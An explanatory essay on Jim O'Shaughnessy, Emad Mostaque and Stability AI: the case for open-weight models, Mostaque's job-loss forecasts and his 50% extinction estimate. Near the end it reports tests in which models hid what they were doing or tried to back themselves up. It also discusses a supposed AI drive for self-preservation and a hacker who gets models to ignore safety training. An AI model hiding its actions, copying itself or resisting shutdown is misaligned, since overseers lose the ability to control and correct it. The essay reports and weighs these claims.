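# Jim O'Shaughnessy and Emad Mostaque on Stability AI and open AI models

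## Who the two men are and how O'Shaughnessy came to back Stability AI

Jim O'Shaughnessy is an American investor and author who hosts *Infinite Loops*, a weekly interview podcast. Emad Mostaque is a former hedge fund manager who founded Stability AI, a London company that became known in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an AI model that turns written descriptions into pictures. O'Shaughnessy invested in the company and became its executive chair in September 2022, a role that involves both leading the board and helping run the business. He interviewed Mostaque on the podcast that October. Both men argued that anyone should be able to download, run and alter powerful AI models, and that a few companies should not control them. Mostaque resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and by that June BusinessCloud was describing O'Shaughnessy as the company's retiring chairman.

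### O'Shaughnessy's career

O'Shaughnessy spent most of his working life in quantitative investing, which means choosing shares by numerical rules that have worked on past data rather than by opinions of each company. In *Transcript*, the text of a Bloomberg radio interview, he told Ritholtz (2024) that his interest began at a family dinner when he was 17. His father and uncle were arguing about whether IBM was a good company, mostly by discussing its chairman, and he asked whether it would make more sense to look at IBM's earnings and share price. Around 1980 he gathered figures by hand on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, going back to about 1935, and found that the ten shares with the lowest prices relative to earnings had done far better than the ten with the highest. His best-known book, *What Works on Wall Street*, extended this kind of test to about half a century of data on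 the wider market. It included companies that had gone bankrupt or been taken over, since leaving them out makes almost any strategy look better than it was.

In 1999 he started Netfolio, an online investment adviser that let customers remove any company they disliked and replace it with the next-best one. By his own account, the technology was not quite ready. He then went to the investment bank Bear Stearns, where his group grew to manage about $14 billion, and left in 2007 to set up O'Shaughnessy Asset Management. (Advisor Perspectives' *AI, capitalism, & the great reshuffle* (2023) dates that firm to 1988, but this is probably the date of his earlier company, O'Shaughnessy Capital Management.) The new firm's main invention was Canvas, software that lets a financial adviser build a separate index portfolio for each client. Canvas attracted Franklin Templeton, which managed more than a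 trillion dollars and bought the whole firm in 2021 for an undisclosed sum.

O'Shaughnessy told Ritholtz that he came to machine learning because he saw it as the next frontier for quantitative investing, where most practitioners were by then using much the same methods. He had also been trying to sell personalised products since Netfolio, and he later said that Stability AI would likewise sell models tailored to each client, trained on that client's private data.

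His current company, O'Shaughnessy Ventures, opened to the public on 1 January 2023. It makes early-stage investments, produces films and media, and awards $100,000 fellowships for a year's work on a project of the fellow's choosing, with no claim on the results. It does not invest other people's money, so O'Shaughnessy answers to no outside investors. The company is based on what he calls the Great Reshuffle, a period in which, in his view, technology rearranges work and institutions and gives a chance to talented people whom the older arrangements overlooked. *Calling all creators*, the company's launch announcement, attributes this to a pandemic that made location matter less, rapid advances in AI, and independent media that weakened the old gatekeepers. Somebody who believes this has a reason to like freely available AI models even without a financial stake in them, because they give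 a powerful tool to people without connections or capital.

### Mostaque, Stability AI and Stable Diffusion

Mostaque comes from Jordan and grew up in Bangladesh and the United Kingdom. *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder*, by the Fortune reporters Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), is the fullest account of his time at Stability AI and draws on 20 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents. Former colleagues described him as charismatic and kind, but also forgetful and disorganised. He founded the company more than two years before Stable Diffusion appeared. Until the summer of 2022 it was funded by family, friends and small investors, and a former employee described its finances as "very hand-to-mouth". Its London office was above a fried chicken shop. In June 2023 Forbes published allegations that he had exaggerated his credentials and the company's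 partnerships, which he denied. Since leaving, he has founded Intelligent Internet and written *The Last Economy*, a book on economics in the age of AI, which he discussed on The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*.

Stable Diffusion generates images from text by removing noise. Its makers added random noise to a very large number of captioned images and trained a neural network to predict what they had added. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over a series of steps, each guided by the user's text. It works on a compressed version of the picture, which reduces the computation enough for the model to run on a good home graphics card. Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and at Runway, a New York company that makes AI tools for video, developed the model. Stability AI supplied the computing power for training and led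 the public release. Mathews and Garfinkle call the company the "driving force" behind Stable Diffusion, which seems fair as a description of its role in funding and publicity, but less so of its role in the invention.

The release stood out because it included the weights, the roughly one billion numbers that the neural network adjusted during training and that hold everything it learned. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machine without asking its makers. They can also fine-tune it by training it a little further on their own material, such as one artist's drawings or a studio's game characters, and remove any filter that came with it. The makers cannot take the weights back afterwards. A model that people can download and alter in this way, within the terms of its licence, is called an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's rival image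 generator DALL-E 2, only through its owner's service. Stability AI said in August 2026 that Stable Diffusion models had been downloaded more than 350 million times in total.

In its strict sense, "open source" AI requires the code, the weights and enough information about the training data for somebody else to rebuild the model. Mostaque and O'Shaughnessy both use the term loosely, for models with downloadable weights. In a public question-and-answer session on Twitter on 11 January 2023, O'Shaughnessy told a listener that open source did not mean Stability AI would be open about everything. He said the company would keep releasing its latest general model with the weights, but the models it trained for paying clients would stay private. O'Shaughnessy Ventures published an edited transcript of the session.

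He also overstated how new the release was when he told Ritholtz that nobody had previously released a model with all of its weights. GPT-J, a language model that a questioner brought up in the January session, had been free to download since 2021. Stable Diffusion was the first image generator that came close to the best closed ones and that an ordinary user could run at home.

### The 2022 funding round

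Stability AI showed its image generator to the public in early August 2022. About ten days later, Mathews and Garfinkle report, a member of the investment team at Coatue, a New York hedge fund, wrote to Mostaque that it was surprising how few AI developers were truly open source. Within another ten days, Mostaque was telling people he had an offer. In September, Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. Lightspeed Venture Partners, a Silicon Valley firm, then joined as co-lead, and the round closed on 19 September, raising $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Weeks before, smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million. Stability AI counted this as its "seed" round, the first proper stage of start-up funding, when the median technology company is worth about $12 million. It announced the round on 17 October at a party in San Francisco's Exploratorium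 museum. Relations between Mostaque and the two lead investors soured within months.

O'Shaughnessy revealed his investment in late September 2022, before his new company had a website. *Calling all creators* says that he "let the cat out the bag" and that his staff hurriedly put up a page, which drew nearly 1,000 subscribers in less than a day. Ritholtz dates his start as executive chair to the same month. Mathews and Garfinkle describe him as an early investor. *Calling all creators* doesn't state how much he invested or the price he paid. The price matters because anyone who bought at the $100 million valuation had gained tenfold on paper by the time the round closed.

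O'Shaughnessy was not a technical appointment, and he joked in January 2023 that his main job as chairman was to translate "genius techie into human". For example, engineers described the company's computing power as a cluster of so many chips, while he described it as what he thought was the ninth largest supercomputer in the world. His circle and the company's had at least one earlier connection. Daniel Jeffries, a futurist who advised Stability AI in its early days and was briefly an executive there, had been a guest on *Infinite Loops* in April 2021. It is unclear whether Jeffries helped bring the two men together.

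### Why he invested

O'Shaughnessy described how he came to invest in Stability AI when his son Patrick interviewed him on Infinite Loops' *O'Shaughnessy Ventures is Here* (2023), the launch episode of 1 January. Ten days later, in the Twitter session, a listener asked what Stability AI was and why he was involved, and O'Shaughnessy explained his reasons at length.

O'Shaughnessy called one of his reasons for backing Stability AI philosophical. He said he has grandchildren and wants them to grow up in a world that is "not a giant panopticon controlled by a few" (a panopticon is a prison laid out so that one guard can watch every cell). He gave Ritholtz the same reason in May 2024, after Mostaque had left the company. He did not deny that the technology has dangers, but compared it to fire, which people kept using while they set up fire departments and alarms.

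He also thought that open models would turn out better because of what he calls cognitive diversity. He argued that no small group, however clever, can foresee every use of a general tool, so a group that lets everybody try will learn more. He pointed to the months after August 2022, when outsiders built about 200 applications and other additions on Stable Diffusion, including uses that the company's own experts told him they had never thought of. He said 50,000 programmers were working on Stability AI's models, and compared the effort to Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the internet's servers.

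The number of applications is decent evidence that releasing the weights produces variety. The comparison with Linux is weaker. Programmers can send improvements back to Linux for everyone to use, but fine-tuning an image model produces a separate variant, and the next general model still needs a training run that only a well-funded organisation can pay for. O'Shaughnessy more or less conceded this later in the same session, when he listed what it takes to build such models (chips, talent, data and a lot of money) and reckoned that only two specialist companies, OpenAI and Stability AI, had all of it. If he was right, openness depended on one company's willingness to keep giving its work away. The owner of a closed model can also offer fine-tuning through its own service, as OpenAI already did with some language models, so his claim that fine-tuning is impossible without the weights was not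 quite true. But customers of such a service work on the owner's terms and never hold the fine-tuned model.

O'Shaughnessy also liked the business plan. He expected Stability AI to make money by training private models for companies with valuable material of their own, such as film studios and game makers, who would keep all the rights. To win their trust, it would be "kind of a Switzerland," with no ties to any large technology company and no products that competed with customers like Adobe or Canva. He pointed to Red Hat, which built a large business around free software. He also liked that Stability AI shared its computing power with outside projects.

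Mathews and Garfinkle's reporting partly contradicts this account. Stability AI's first product was its own image editor, DreamStudio, and it experimented with other paid consumer products. A former employee told them that for a long time the company gave its models away and looked for revenue elsewhere. It bought computing power from Amazon under contract and was behind on its payments until the money from Coatue and Lightspeed arrived. This suggests that his commercial reason described a plan more than an existing business, though it doesn't count against his first two reasons.

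### The interview and his interest in it

O'Shaughnessy held a financial stake in Mostaque's company, Stability AI, and chaired its board when he interviewed Mostaque for *Infinite Loops*. He stood to gain if listeners came to believe that open models would win. The episode came out on 18 October 2022 (Infinite Loops, 2022), the day after Stability AI announced its billion-dollar valuation.

He did not hide any of this. The show notes describe him as Stability AI's "recently announced" executive chair and link to his announcement of the appointment. In the January session, after praising open models at length, he remarked that he was "obviously talking my book", a trader's expression for recommending what one already owns. His liking for openness also does not seem to come only from the investment. One of his first fellowships went to a researcher in open source quantum computing, on terms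 that gave O'Shaughnessy no share in the outcome. Still, disclosing his interest did not make him a sceptical interviewer. The interview is good evidence of what the two men believed and how they argued for it, but not of whether they were right.

Mostaque has one documented appearance on the podcast *Infinite Loops*, in episode 128. Play Podcasts' catalogue of the show had 322 episodes by May 2026. It includes bonus episodes and live recordings, such as an October 2021 Twitter conversation with the writer Tim Urban, so it would probably include any live session with Mostaque too. His name does not appear in the listings for December 2020 to October 2021 or for late December 2025 to early May 2026. There may be a second recording from the years between, but none has come to light.

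## The case for open models in the October 2022 conversation

Episode 128 of *Infinite Loops* runs for an hour and 14 minutes. The notes to O'Shaughnessy's *Emad Mostaque — The Future of AI* (2022) list its topics: open against closed AI, safety, education, storytelling, "clean" data, alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend), the panopticon, and the claim that closed AI is a bad business. They don't show who argued what. The best evidence of the arguments is what the two men said elsewhere, mostly within the next four months. Mostaque spoke on other podcasts, and O'Shaughnessy held a question-and-answer session in January 2023. One heading in the notes is about how open AI will lead to better outcomes for safety, not whether it will, but that is weak evidence of how hard O'Shaughnessy pressed his guest.

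### What each man argued

Mostaque treated AI as a public good. In November 2022 he said on the machine learning podcast Gradient Dissent that society has to decide what should be open and what should be closed, which he considered separately from what is good for business. Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque* gives the transcript. On whether private companies should run the tools that allow anyone to be creative or educated, he said "Probably not." He had made a related point earlier on the technology podcast Hard Fork, three days after the *Infinite Loops* episode. According to the description of The New York Times' *Generative AI is Here. Who Should Control It?*, he called Stable Diffusion "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression", provided that it stayed out of the hands of a few censorious technology giants.

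O'Shaughnessy had the same worry about gatekeepers. In O'Shaughnessy Ventures' *Jim's AMA 11 January 2023* (2023), he described a panopticon in which a few companies tell his grandchildren "what they can and can't do" with a very powerful technology. He added the argument from cognitive diversity that a crowd of outsiders will find uses no small team could foresee. Other observers had given this argument some support by then. In *Can small models outperform large models?*, the description of a February 2023 interview with Mostaque, Guo credited Stability AI with an "explosive developer ecosystem" around image models.

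O'Shaughnessy (2022) also admitted that openness has risks when he recommended the Hard Fork episode on Twitter on 22 October. He wrote that the episode covered the "potential dangers of truly open AI" and that the company was working hard to reduce them.

Neither man explained step by step why open models should be safer, but the argument seems to depend on three premises: that more people can inspect an open model, that defenders gain at least as much from it as attackers do, and that control by a few companies is more dangerous than wide availability.

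### Can more people inspect an open model?

The case for open models here rests mostly on O'Shaughnessy's comparison with Linux. Daniel Jeffries, the former Stability AI executive, makes the same case more fully in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*. He points out that open source is the basis for 90% of the world's software and that Linux runs even the training labs of companies that argue against open AI. He attributes this to a "virtuous cycle of safety and stability and usefulness". For ordinary software, he is mostly right. A programmer who distrusts some part of Linux can read the code and propose a fix, which then reaches other users as an update. But a fault in readable code can still go unnoticed for a long time. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web, from 2012 until 2014.

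Weights are much harder to inspect than code, because nobody can read through a billion numbers and see what a model will do with an unusual request. Defenders of open models can reply that inspecting a model mostly means testing it, and that outsiders who hold the weights can test as much as they like. They can watch the network's internal activity, retrain it to see what changes, and publish the results without asking permission. This is a real advantage for research, since the owner of a closed model can suspend a critic's account or replace the model halfway through a study.

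Finding a fault does not fix it, however, as the history of Stable Diffusion shows. Its makers trained it on pictures from LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links with captions. Because the list was public, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory could search it, and he reported in December 2023 that it included more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. No outsider could have searched a closed company's private data this way, and an open-weight release need not include the training data either. By the time of Thiel's report, people had been downloading the models for 16 months, and nobody could correct the copies they already had.

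### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

O'Shaughnessy answered the risk of misuse with his comparison to fire. The comparison is a bit generous because, unlike a fire, an attacker looks for the least protected target.

The main objection is that release is permanent. The owner of a closed model can correct it, withdraw it, or ban a customer who misuses it. Once the weights are released, the owner can do none of this with the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Stable Diffusion's filter for sexual images was a separate piece of code that anyone running the model at home could switch off. Language models usually hold their safeguards in the weights, as a trained habit of refusing certain requests, but further training can change that. *Navigating the Open-Source AI Landscape* describes how cheap this training had become by 2023. After the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA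 leaked, researchers trained it on answers from ChatGPT and produced a capable chatbot, Alpaca, in three hours for $600. They were not trying to remove safeguards, but others can use the same method to do so.

People close to the open-source movement have taken this seriously. Connor Leahy, who founded and led EleutherAI, the volunteer group that made GPT-J, moved to a closed company working on alignment. Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him, links the move to how fast AI was advancing and how far the ability to control it lagged behind. Politicians objected too. The Hard Fork episode's notes include a press release in which the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo urged the government to address "unsafe A.I. practices".

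One good reply is that attackers can find other tools if open models are unavailable. Another is that defenders can run an open model inside their own network, without sending sensitive files to another company. But some defenders gain more than others. A company with its own security staff can use an open model to look for flaws in its software and fix them before someone else finds them. A small hospital or town council may have nobody to do this, and cheap automation makes such places more worthwhile to attack.

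A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing the relevant material from the training data. This is unlikely to work completely for a skill such as hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the model on the missing material.

How much harm open-weight models can do also depends on how far they are behind closed ones. Mostaque expected a lasting gap. The newsletter Prompt Hunt quotes him telling an interviewer that closed developers can always take an open model and extend it. Such a gap gives defenders some time to prepare with better tools, if closed companies give them early access. But that protection depends on closed companies staying ahead, which is awkward for an argument that began with distrust of them.

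### Is concentrated control the greater danger?

An email suggests that the two men had reason to fear that a leading company would try to keep newcomers out. On 1 October 2022, 17 days before the episode came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on home computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Altman thought the release would help discourage others from publishing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. The email came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduces it. It also complicates the case for open models as a remedy, since Altman wanted to use a freely available model to discourage competitors.

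The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has described a more extreme version of the danger. He told Rodriguez in a podcast interview that one to five companies might each run a million copies of their one to three smartest systems. In that case, about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything". He added that nobody can yet choose those minds' values, because nobody has solved alignment.

That last point is also a problem for open release. O'Shaughnessy's panopticon is about people who control AI and use it to control others, and giving everyone a copy is a sensible response to that. But if the makers can't control the system, more copies only mean more systems that nobody controls. Mostaque acknowledged in May 2023 that in the worst case AI "basically controls humanity" (Mollman, 2023, *A.I. 'controls humanity' in the worst-case scenario*).

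Another difficulty is that open weights spread the use of a model much more than the ability to build one. Mostaque's later remarks support this. In Into the Impossible's *Emad Mostaque*, he predicts that the big AI laboratories will shift to making discoveries themselves. The host introduces this as the reason they hold models they will never release. If Mostaque is right, the public could have excellent open models and still be far behind the most important companies.

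The best reply is that keeping models secret may protect less than it appears to. LLaMA's weights leaked within weeks of Meta sharing them with researchers. Kokotajlo says security experts at the major laboratories have told him that the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated their companies and could take what it wanted. This argument is strong for rival governments but weaker for ordinary criminals, who would find it far harder to steal a model than to download one.

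This premise seems the best supported of the three as an account of a danger, but it doesn't lead directly to open weights. Someone who fears concentrated control could also ask for outside audits, competition law or publicly funded computing power, and could want open weights for some models but not for the most capable. Mostaque allowed for such a mixture when he told the same interviewer that there is a place for both open and closed models.

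### Clean data

The notes to episode 128 include the question "What is 'clean' data?" but don't answer it. The phrase can mean data without errors or duplicates, without harmful material, or that the developer has a right to use. The large public collections of the time were not clean in most of these senses. *Navigating the Open-Source AI Landscape* describes the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection used to train several open language models. The Pile contained books, medical research and the emails of employees at Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001.

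O'Shaughnessy came to the subject with strong views from his investing career. In the May 2024 interview with Ritholtz, which appears in full in Bloomberg's *Jim O'Shaughnessy on How AI Will Change Everything From Arts to Stocks* (2024), he recalls finding that different suppliers of financial data could give very different numbers. He had his research team spend several years cleaning the data, which made him unpopular with them. He makes a similar point about AI, saying that a model's value to the people who train it depends on the quality of the data they use. This is an argument about accuracy, and it suits a company that sells private models trained on a client's own records.

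Cleaning training data for safety, however, can conflict with what users want. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, and the company loosened the filter in the next version, released about two weeks later. Developers who give their models away have to please users, because users who dislike a new version can keep using the old one.

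### Education and storytelling

From the start, Mostaque argued that private companies should probably not control education or creativity. O'Shaughnessy agreed that education needed changing, and in the January session he called schooling for younger children "an antiquated system". The episode's notes also include the question of whether AI could raise IQs worldwide. They mention one book, Joseph Henrich's *The WEIRDest People in the World*, which argues that institutions and habits such as widespread reading changed how people in the West think.

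The case for open weights in schools is partly practical. A school could run a model without an internet connection, pay no fee for each pupil, and adapt it to a local language or syllabus. Those are good reasons in a poor district with a bad connection. Elsewhere, a cheap closed service might teach just as well. A downloaded model also needs computers and somebody to maintain them. Whether either kind of model helps children learn is a separate question.

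O'Shaughnessy has said more about storytelling, where he has a business interest because his company makes films and publishes books. He told Ritholtz that AI would let people who had never had access to Hollywood make films. He wants to use it to translate books into other languages and to copy an author's voice so that the author can "read" the audiobook in French or Russian. But he predicted a flood of films and other material made only by AI, most of it bad, and said the winning approach would be a person working with a machine, which he calls the centaur model.

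His example was Wand, a start-up he had invested in. An artist feeds their own pictures into Wand's model, asks for variations, reworks the ones they like and sends them back for another round. One artist told him they would never have thought of the result themselves. This is an investor's anecdote, but it illustrates the kind of use he had in mind when he argued for letting people adapt models to their own work.

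### The theme in later episodes

O'Shaughnessy returned to the subject with other guests. In June 2023 he spoke for more than two hours with Brian Roemmele, a researcher and writer on technology. The notes to that conversation (O'Shaughnessy, 2023, *Brian Roemmele*) list the need for "locally run AI models", which run on the user's own computer, and "AI as Promethean fire", which is similar to the comparison O'Shaughnessy had used in January.

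In February 2024 O'Shaughnessy interviewed the essayist Rohit Krishnan about Krishnan's book *Building God*. *Rohit Krishnan — Demystifying AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2024) lists regulation and "Open Source, Closed Source & Big Brother" among its topics. As with episode 128, the notes to both conversations list topics but not positions. They do show that while he chaired Stability AI, O'Shaughnessy kept discussing open and closed source with guests who did not run the company.

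By May 2024 his own case had become more personal. He told Ritholtz that he was a "huge believer in private AIs", because people will let a model see much more of their lives if they know that nobody else has access to it. He imagined many small AI agents doing particular jobs for each person, while others expected one great model to work everything out. Open weights have a clear advantage here, since a person who runs the model at home does not have to trust a company's promise about their data. This argument also avoids most of the dispute about attackers and defenders, because a private assistant may not need to be nearly as powerful as the best models.

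## Jobs, risk and timelines, where the two men part

O'Shaughnessy and Mostaque agreed about open models while they led Stability AI, but they were already beginning to differ about the dangers of AI. In March 2023 Mostaque signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI training runs. In an interview published that October, O'Shaughnessy said AI was nowhere near the point of needing strict legal limits. Mostaque has since become much more worried about both people's jobs and their survival.

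### The Great Reshuffle

The interviewer was Dave Nadig of VettaFi, a company that supplies data and indexes for investment funds. Neuwirth (2023) published the transcript in *Dave Nadig and Jim O'Shaughnessy Talk AI, Capitalism*, which ETF Trends also carries.

O'Shaughnessy said the Great Reshuffle began with the internet, which let people work and form communities with others anywhere in the world. Little changed at first because habits take years to catch up with new technology, as he had learned from Netfolio. Video-meeting software already existed, but few people had needed it until the pandemic, which brought working from home forward by perhaps seven years. A friend at a large investment bank told him its revenue rose by about 40% once senior bankers could meet clients by video instead of flying to Tokyo.

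He expected people who work with their hands, such as plumbers and physical therapists, to have a great decade, and junior staff who do repetitive office work, such as bankers and actuaries, to lose out. But he thought AI would mostly take away their drudgery. An actuary who no longer spent 40% of the week copying and pasting could use that time to think of new ways to measure risk.

There is a good case for this view. Most jobs are a mixture of tasks, and a person who hands the dull ones to a machine may become more valuable at the rest. People also change their habits slowly, which gives workers time to adjust. Cheap tools help newcomers too. O'Shaughnessy had wanted to start an AI investment firm called Gray Swan but gave up because the computing cost too much. By 2023 he thought renting computing power over the internet might make such a firm possible.

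The argument is weakest on the actuary's free time, because the employer decides what happens to it and may prefer to employ fewer actuaries. Junior staff also learn the trade by doing the dull work, so a firm that automates it needs another way to train future senior staff.

Nadig introduced the conversation as partly about the balance between labour and capital, and asked how AI's investors could make a profit while everyone else benefited. O'Shaughnessy replied that small models were becoming efficient enough to run on a phone, and that companies like Apple might give away AI tutors with their devices. He said the world already had huge disparities in income and assets and did not need an "intelligence disparity" as well. This reasonably answers who gets to use AI, but not how people will earn a living if AI does the work they are now paid for, a problem Mostaque took up later.

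### From the pause letter to universal basic AI

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, organised the letter that Mostaque signed. It called for developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, from about April 2026, Mostaque told Shapira that he signed because he needed a break himself and because there had been almost no public discussion of where the technology was going. The pause would have had little effect on Stability AI, since it had no model of that size. But Mostaque also signed a later statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

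By late 2024 Mostaque had left Stability AI and put his p(doom), the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, at 50%. He set no time limit on the figure, which he discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*. He also said that humanity's chances might be even worse without AI, so the 50% was not an estimate of how much danger AI adds.

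Mostaque's remedy was "universal basic AI", meaning everyone should have an AI assistant that works for them and that outsiders can examine. In the system he described, a few large computing centres would train general models and maintain a shared body of knowledge, smaller centres would adapt the models to fields such as medicine, and personal assistants would run on people's own devices. He wanted to publish most of the training data along with the models, which is close to open source AI in the strict sense and goes further than most open-weight releases. A new cryptocurrency would help pay for the system.

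By 2026 he had added "state champions", companies that would run the system in each state or country like a public utility, with every citizen owning a share. This answers Nadig's question more directly than O'Shaughnessy did, because citizens would own part of the business as well as use its product. It is unclear how much the shares would pay.

### How cheap thinking could cost people their wages

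Mostaque published *The Last Economy* in about August 2025. Its first chapter, Intelligent Internet's *The Intelligence Inversion*, begins the argument with the price of thinking. It compares an American writer earning about $35 an hour in early 2023 with GPT-4, which could draft 750 words for about six cents. If the writer needed an hour for the same draft, GPT-4 was nearly 600 times cheaper, although somebody still had to give it instructions and check the result.

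The next step in Mostaque's argument is what he calls the metabolic rift. People need food and homes, so their wages can fall only so far, while a machine needs only electricity. When machines took over physical work, workers could move into jobs that depended on thinking. Mostaque argues that they will have no comparable jobs to move into once machines think better and more cheaply than people. He expects people to keep paying for human singers, barbers and nurses, but doubts that the economy will direct enough money to such work.

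He also told The Cognitive Revolution in September 2025 that he thinks the usual remedies will fail. A central bank normally fights unemployment by lowering interest rates, which encourages companies to borrow and hire. In his scenario, they would borrow to rent more computer chips instead. Governments also collect no income tax from machines' work, and employers can deduct what the machines cost. He calculated that a basic income of $16,000 for every American adult would cost about $5 trillion a year, as much as all the taxes the country collects. His figures are a bit too pessimistic. For about 270 million adults, the cost would be nearer $4.3 trillion, which is still most of the federal budget. The federal government collects roughly $5 trillion, and state and local taxes add to that.

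Mostaque calls the result the abundance trap: expert advice becomes almost free, yet many people become poorer because they used to sell it.

Other researchers take the tax problem seriously. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* puts the average tax on labour in rich countries at 34.9% of the cost of employing someone, and notes that capital is taxed much more lightly. So if income moves from wages to profits, governments lose revenue even when the economy grows. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also expect the tax base to shrink as labour's share of income falls, but they point out that governments can tax "rents", the part of a profit above what an investor needs to make the investment worthwhile, without discouraging investment. In a passage quoted in glia.ca's *Universal Basic Income is an opportunity for the end of Oligarchic Inequity* (2025),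 however, Mostaque predicts that the owners of AI will be powerful enough to resist such taxes.

The weakest part of the book's argument is its history. Mostaque writes that Ford's River Rouge plant went from 100,000 workers in 1930 to 6,000 in 1990, and that the missing 94,000 "found no jobs". Individual workers and towns suffered badly, but total American employment more than doubled over those 60 years. Mostaque's argument depends on AI being different from earlier machines, and the River Rouge example does not show that it is.

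### When the thousand days end

The book is best known for its warning that people have about a thousand days. In the introduction, Intelligent Internet's *The Thousand-Day Window*, Mostaque gives no start date and says only that the clock started before the reader opened the book. He writes that it could be 800 days or 1,200, but not 10,000. He means the time left to change course before the shift becomes irreversible, not that everyone will be out of work on the last day.

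Mostaque and his interviewers have often put the claim more strongly. In Impact Theory's *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World* (2025), the host introduced the claim that the whole structure of the economy would become obsolete within 1,000 days. The description of The Next Big Idea's *How AI Could Change Everything in the Next 1,000 Days* (2026) is similar. Mostaque himself told Issa (2026), in *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren't Going To Stop it*, that people had a thousand days until their jobs were "economically irrelevant".

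The end date depends on which of these statements starts the count:

| Where the claim appears | Date | 1,000 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the book | About August 2025 | About May 2028 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | 28 September 2025 | 24 June 2028 |
| The Next Big Idea | 5 March 2026 | 29 November 2028 |
| Issa | 9 July 2026 | 4 April 2029 |

In the September 2025 interview he said that the world would look very different "1000 days from now", so June 2028 seems the fairest date to hold him to. His range of 800 to 1,200 days would run from December 2027 to January 2029.

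Mostaque may have chosen 1,000 days partly for symmetry, since he remarked in the same interview that ChatGPT had come out just over 1,000 days earlier. He says he based the number on trends in what AI can do, what it costs and how many people use it. But if 1,000 days remained in September 2025, about 716 should have remained by July 2026. He writes in Intelligent Internet's *The Thousandth Day*, the book's epilogue, that the number "no longer matters". That may be true for a reader deciding whether to prepare, but the forecast can't be tested if its deadline keeps moving.

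O'Shaughnessy has also expected progress too soon. In October 2023 he predicted that people would have a capable AI agent on their phones "maybe this year", one that could choose a sister's birthday present and book the restaurant.

### Will people adapt in time?

Mostaque has made one forecast that can be checked against official figures. He agreed with Shapira that American unemployment, then 4.4%, would reach at least 6.4% by April 2028. He expected the rate for young graduates to be at least five percentage points higher still. Shapira had lost $200 on a similar prediction in 2023.

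In late 2024 Mostaque told The Cognitive Revolution that there was no longer any reason to hire call centre workers. More than a year later, when he spoke to Shapira, American unemployment was still low by historical standards. The overall rate could stay low despite heavy losses in one occupation, but it did not yet show the wider disruption he expected.

The longer record gives Mostaque's critics a better argument. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that workers and owners of capital have kept roughly stable shares of national income over the last century, despite labour-saving machines. It also reports about 63 million hires in 2025 and about as many people leaving jobs. A market with that much movement can absorb a lot of layoffs. But unemployment can also rise without many layoffs. An increase of two percentage points is about 3.4 million people. If the number of people leaving jobs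 stayed the same, a fall in hiring of less than 3% a year would produce that increase by April 2028. Mostaque expects companies to stop hiring graduates before they start firing large numbers of people, so layoff announcements are a poor place to look for early signs of what he predicts.

Mostaque has also partly conceded O'Shaughnessy's point that habits change slowly. He told Shapira that Anthropic's AI products had about 11 million subscribers in a world of eight billion people, and that new technology still spreads quite slowly. Both men expect office work to be automated before plumbing, but Mostaque expects plumbing to follow sooner than O'Shaughnessy does. He estimates that a $20,000 humanoid robot would cost about $1.50 an hour, which is right only if it runs for some 13,000 hours and needs no repairs. He accepts that building enough of them will take years.

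Mostaque would have stronger support if economic output rose while labour's share of income fell and displaced workers could not find jobs at similar pay. High unemployment in 2028 would be weaker evidence, because an ordinary recession could also cause it. If most displaced workers found jobs at similar pay and labour's share held steady through mid-2028, the evidence would favour O'Shaughnessy, at least for this period.

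### How likely is catastrophe?

In 2023, O'Shaughnessy worried about what people would do with AI. He described criminals cloning a relative's voice to cheat the elderly, and fake videos aimed at politicians or business rivals. He thought the good uses would far outweigh the bad, and that technology itself was neutral. He saw nuclear bombs as an exception because their only purpose was to kill and destroy.

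Nadig offered a harder comparison, which he had heard from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Governments heavily restrict human cloning even though it could have good uses. O'Shaughnessy accepted strict rules for gene editing but said that AI had not yet reached that level, and that if it did, he would want to take part in the discussion. His optimism was therefore conditional and applied to what he called "narrow AI". The software agents that Mostaque described to Shapira in 2026, which build whole programs with little supervision, are already far from narrow AI.

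Mostaque fears the AI system itself. In the scenario he considers most plausible, a capable system that can copy itself decides that the only way to prevent a rival AI is to get rid of humans. Nobody would have to build it for that purpose. He suggests that such a system may have an inherent drive to keep itself running, and he points to tests in which models hid what they were doing or tried to back themselves up.

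These are reasons to take the danger seriously, but they do not justify a 50% chance of extinction. Mostaque calls the odds a "coin toss" between extinction and abundance, and says there is not much in between. But his book describes two outcomes in between, and people survive in both. In one, a handful of companies control AI and everyone else lives on a small basic income. In the other, frightened countries build rival systems and trust nobody. If these futures are as likely as the book suggests, he should either put the odds of extinction below 50% or stop treating abundance as the only alternative.

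Mostaque's estimate has no deadline, so nothing observed in the next few years could prove it right or wrong. He said he might lower it slightly if a new model resisted Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous hacker who usually gets new models to ignore their safety training within hours. That would be good news about misuse, but a model could resist every hacker and still pursue aims of its own. Tests of whether models become more or less deceptive as they grow more capable would provide better evidence.

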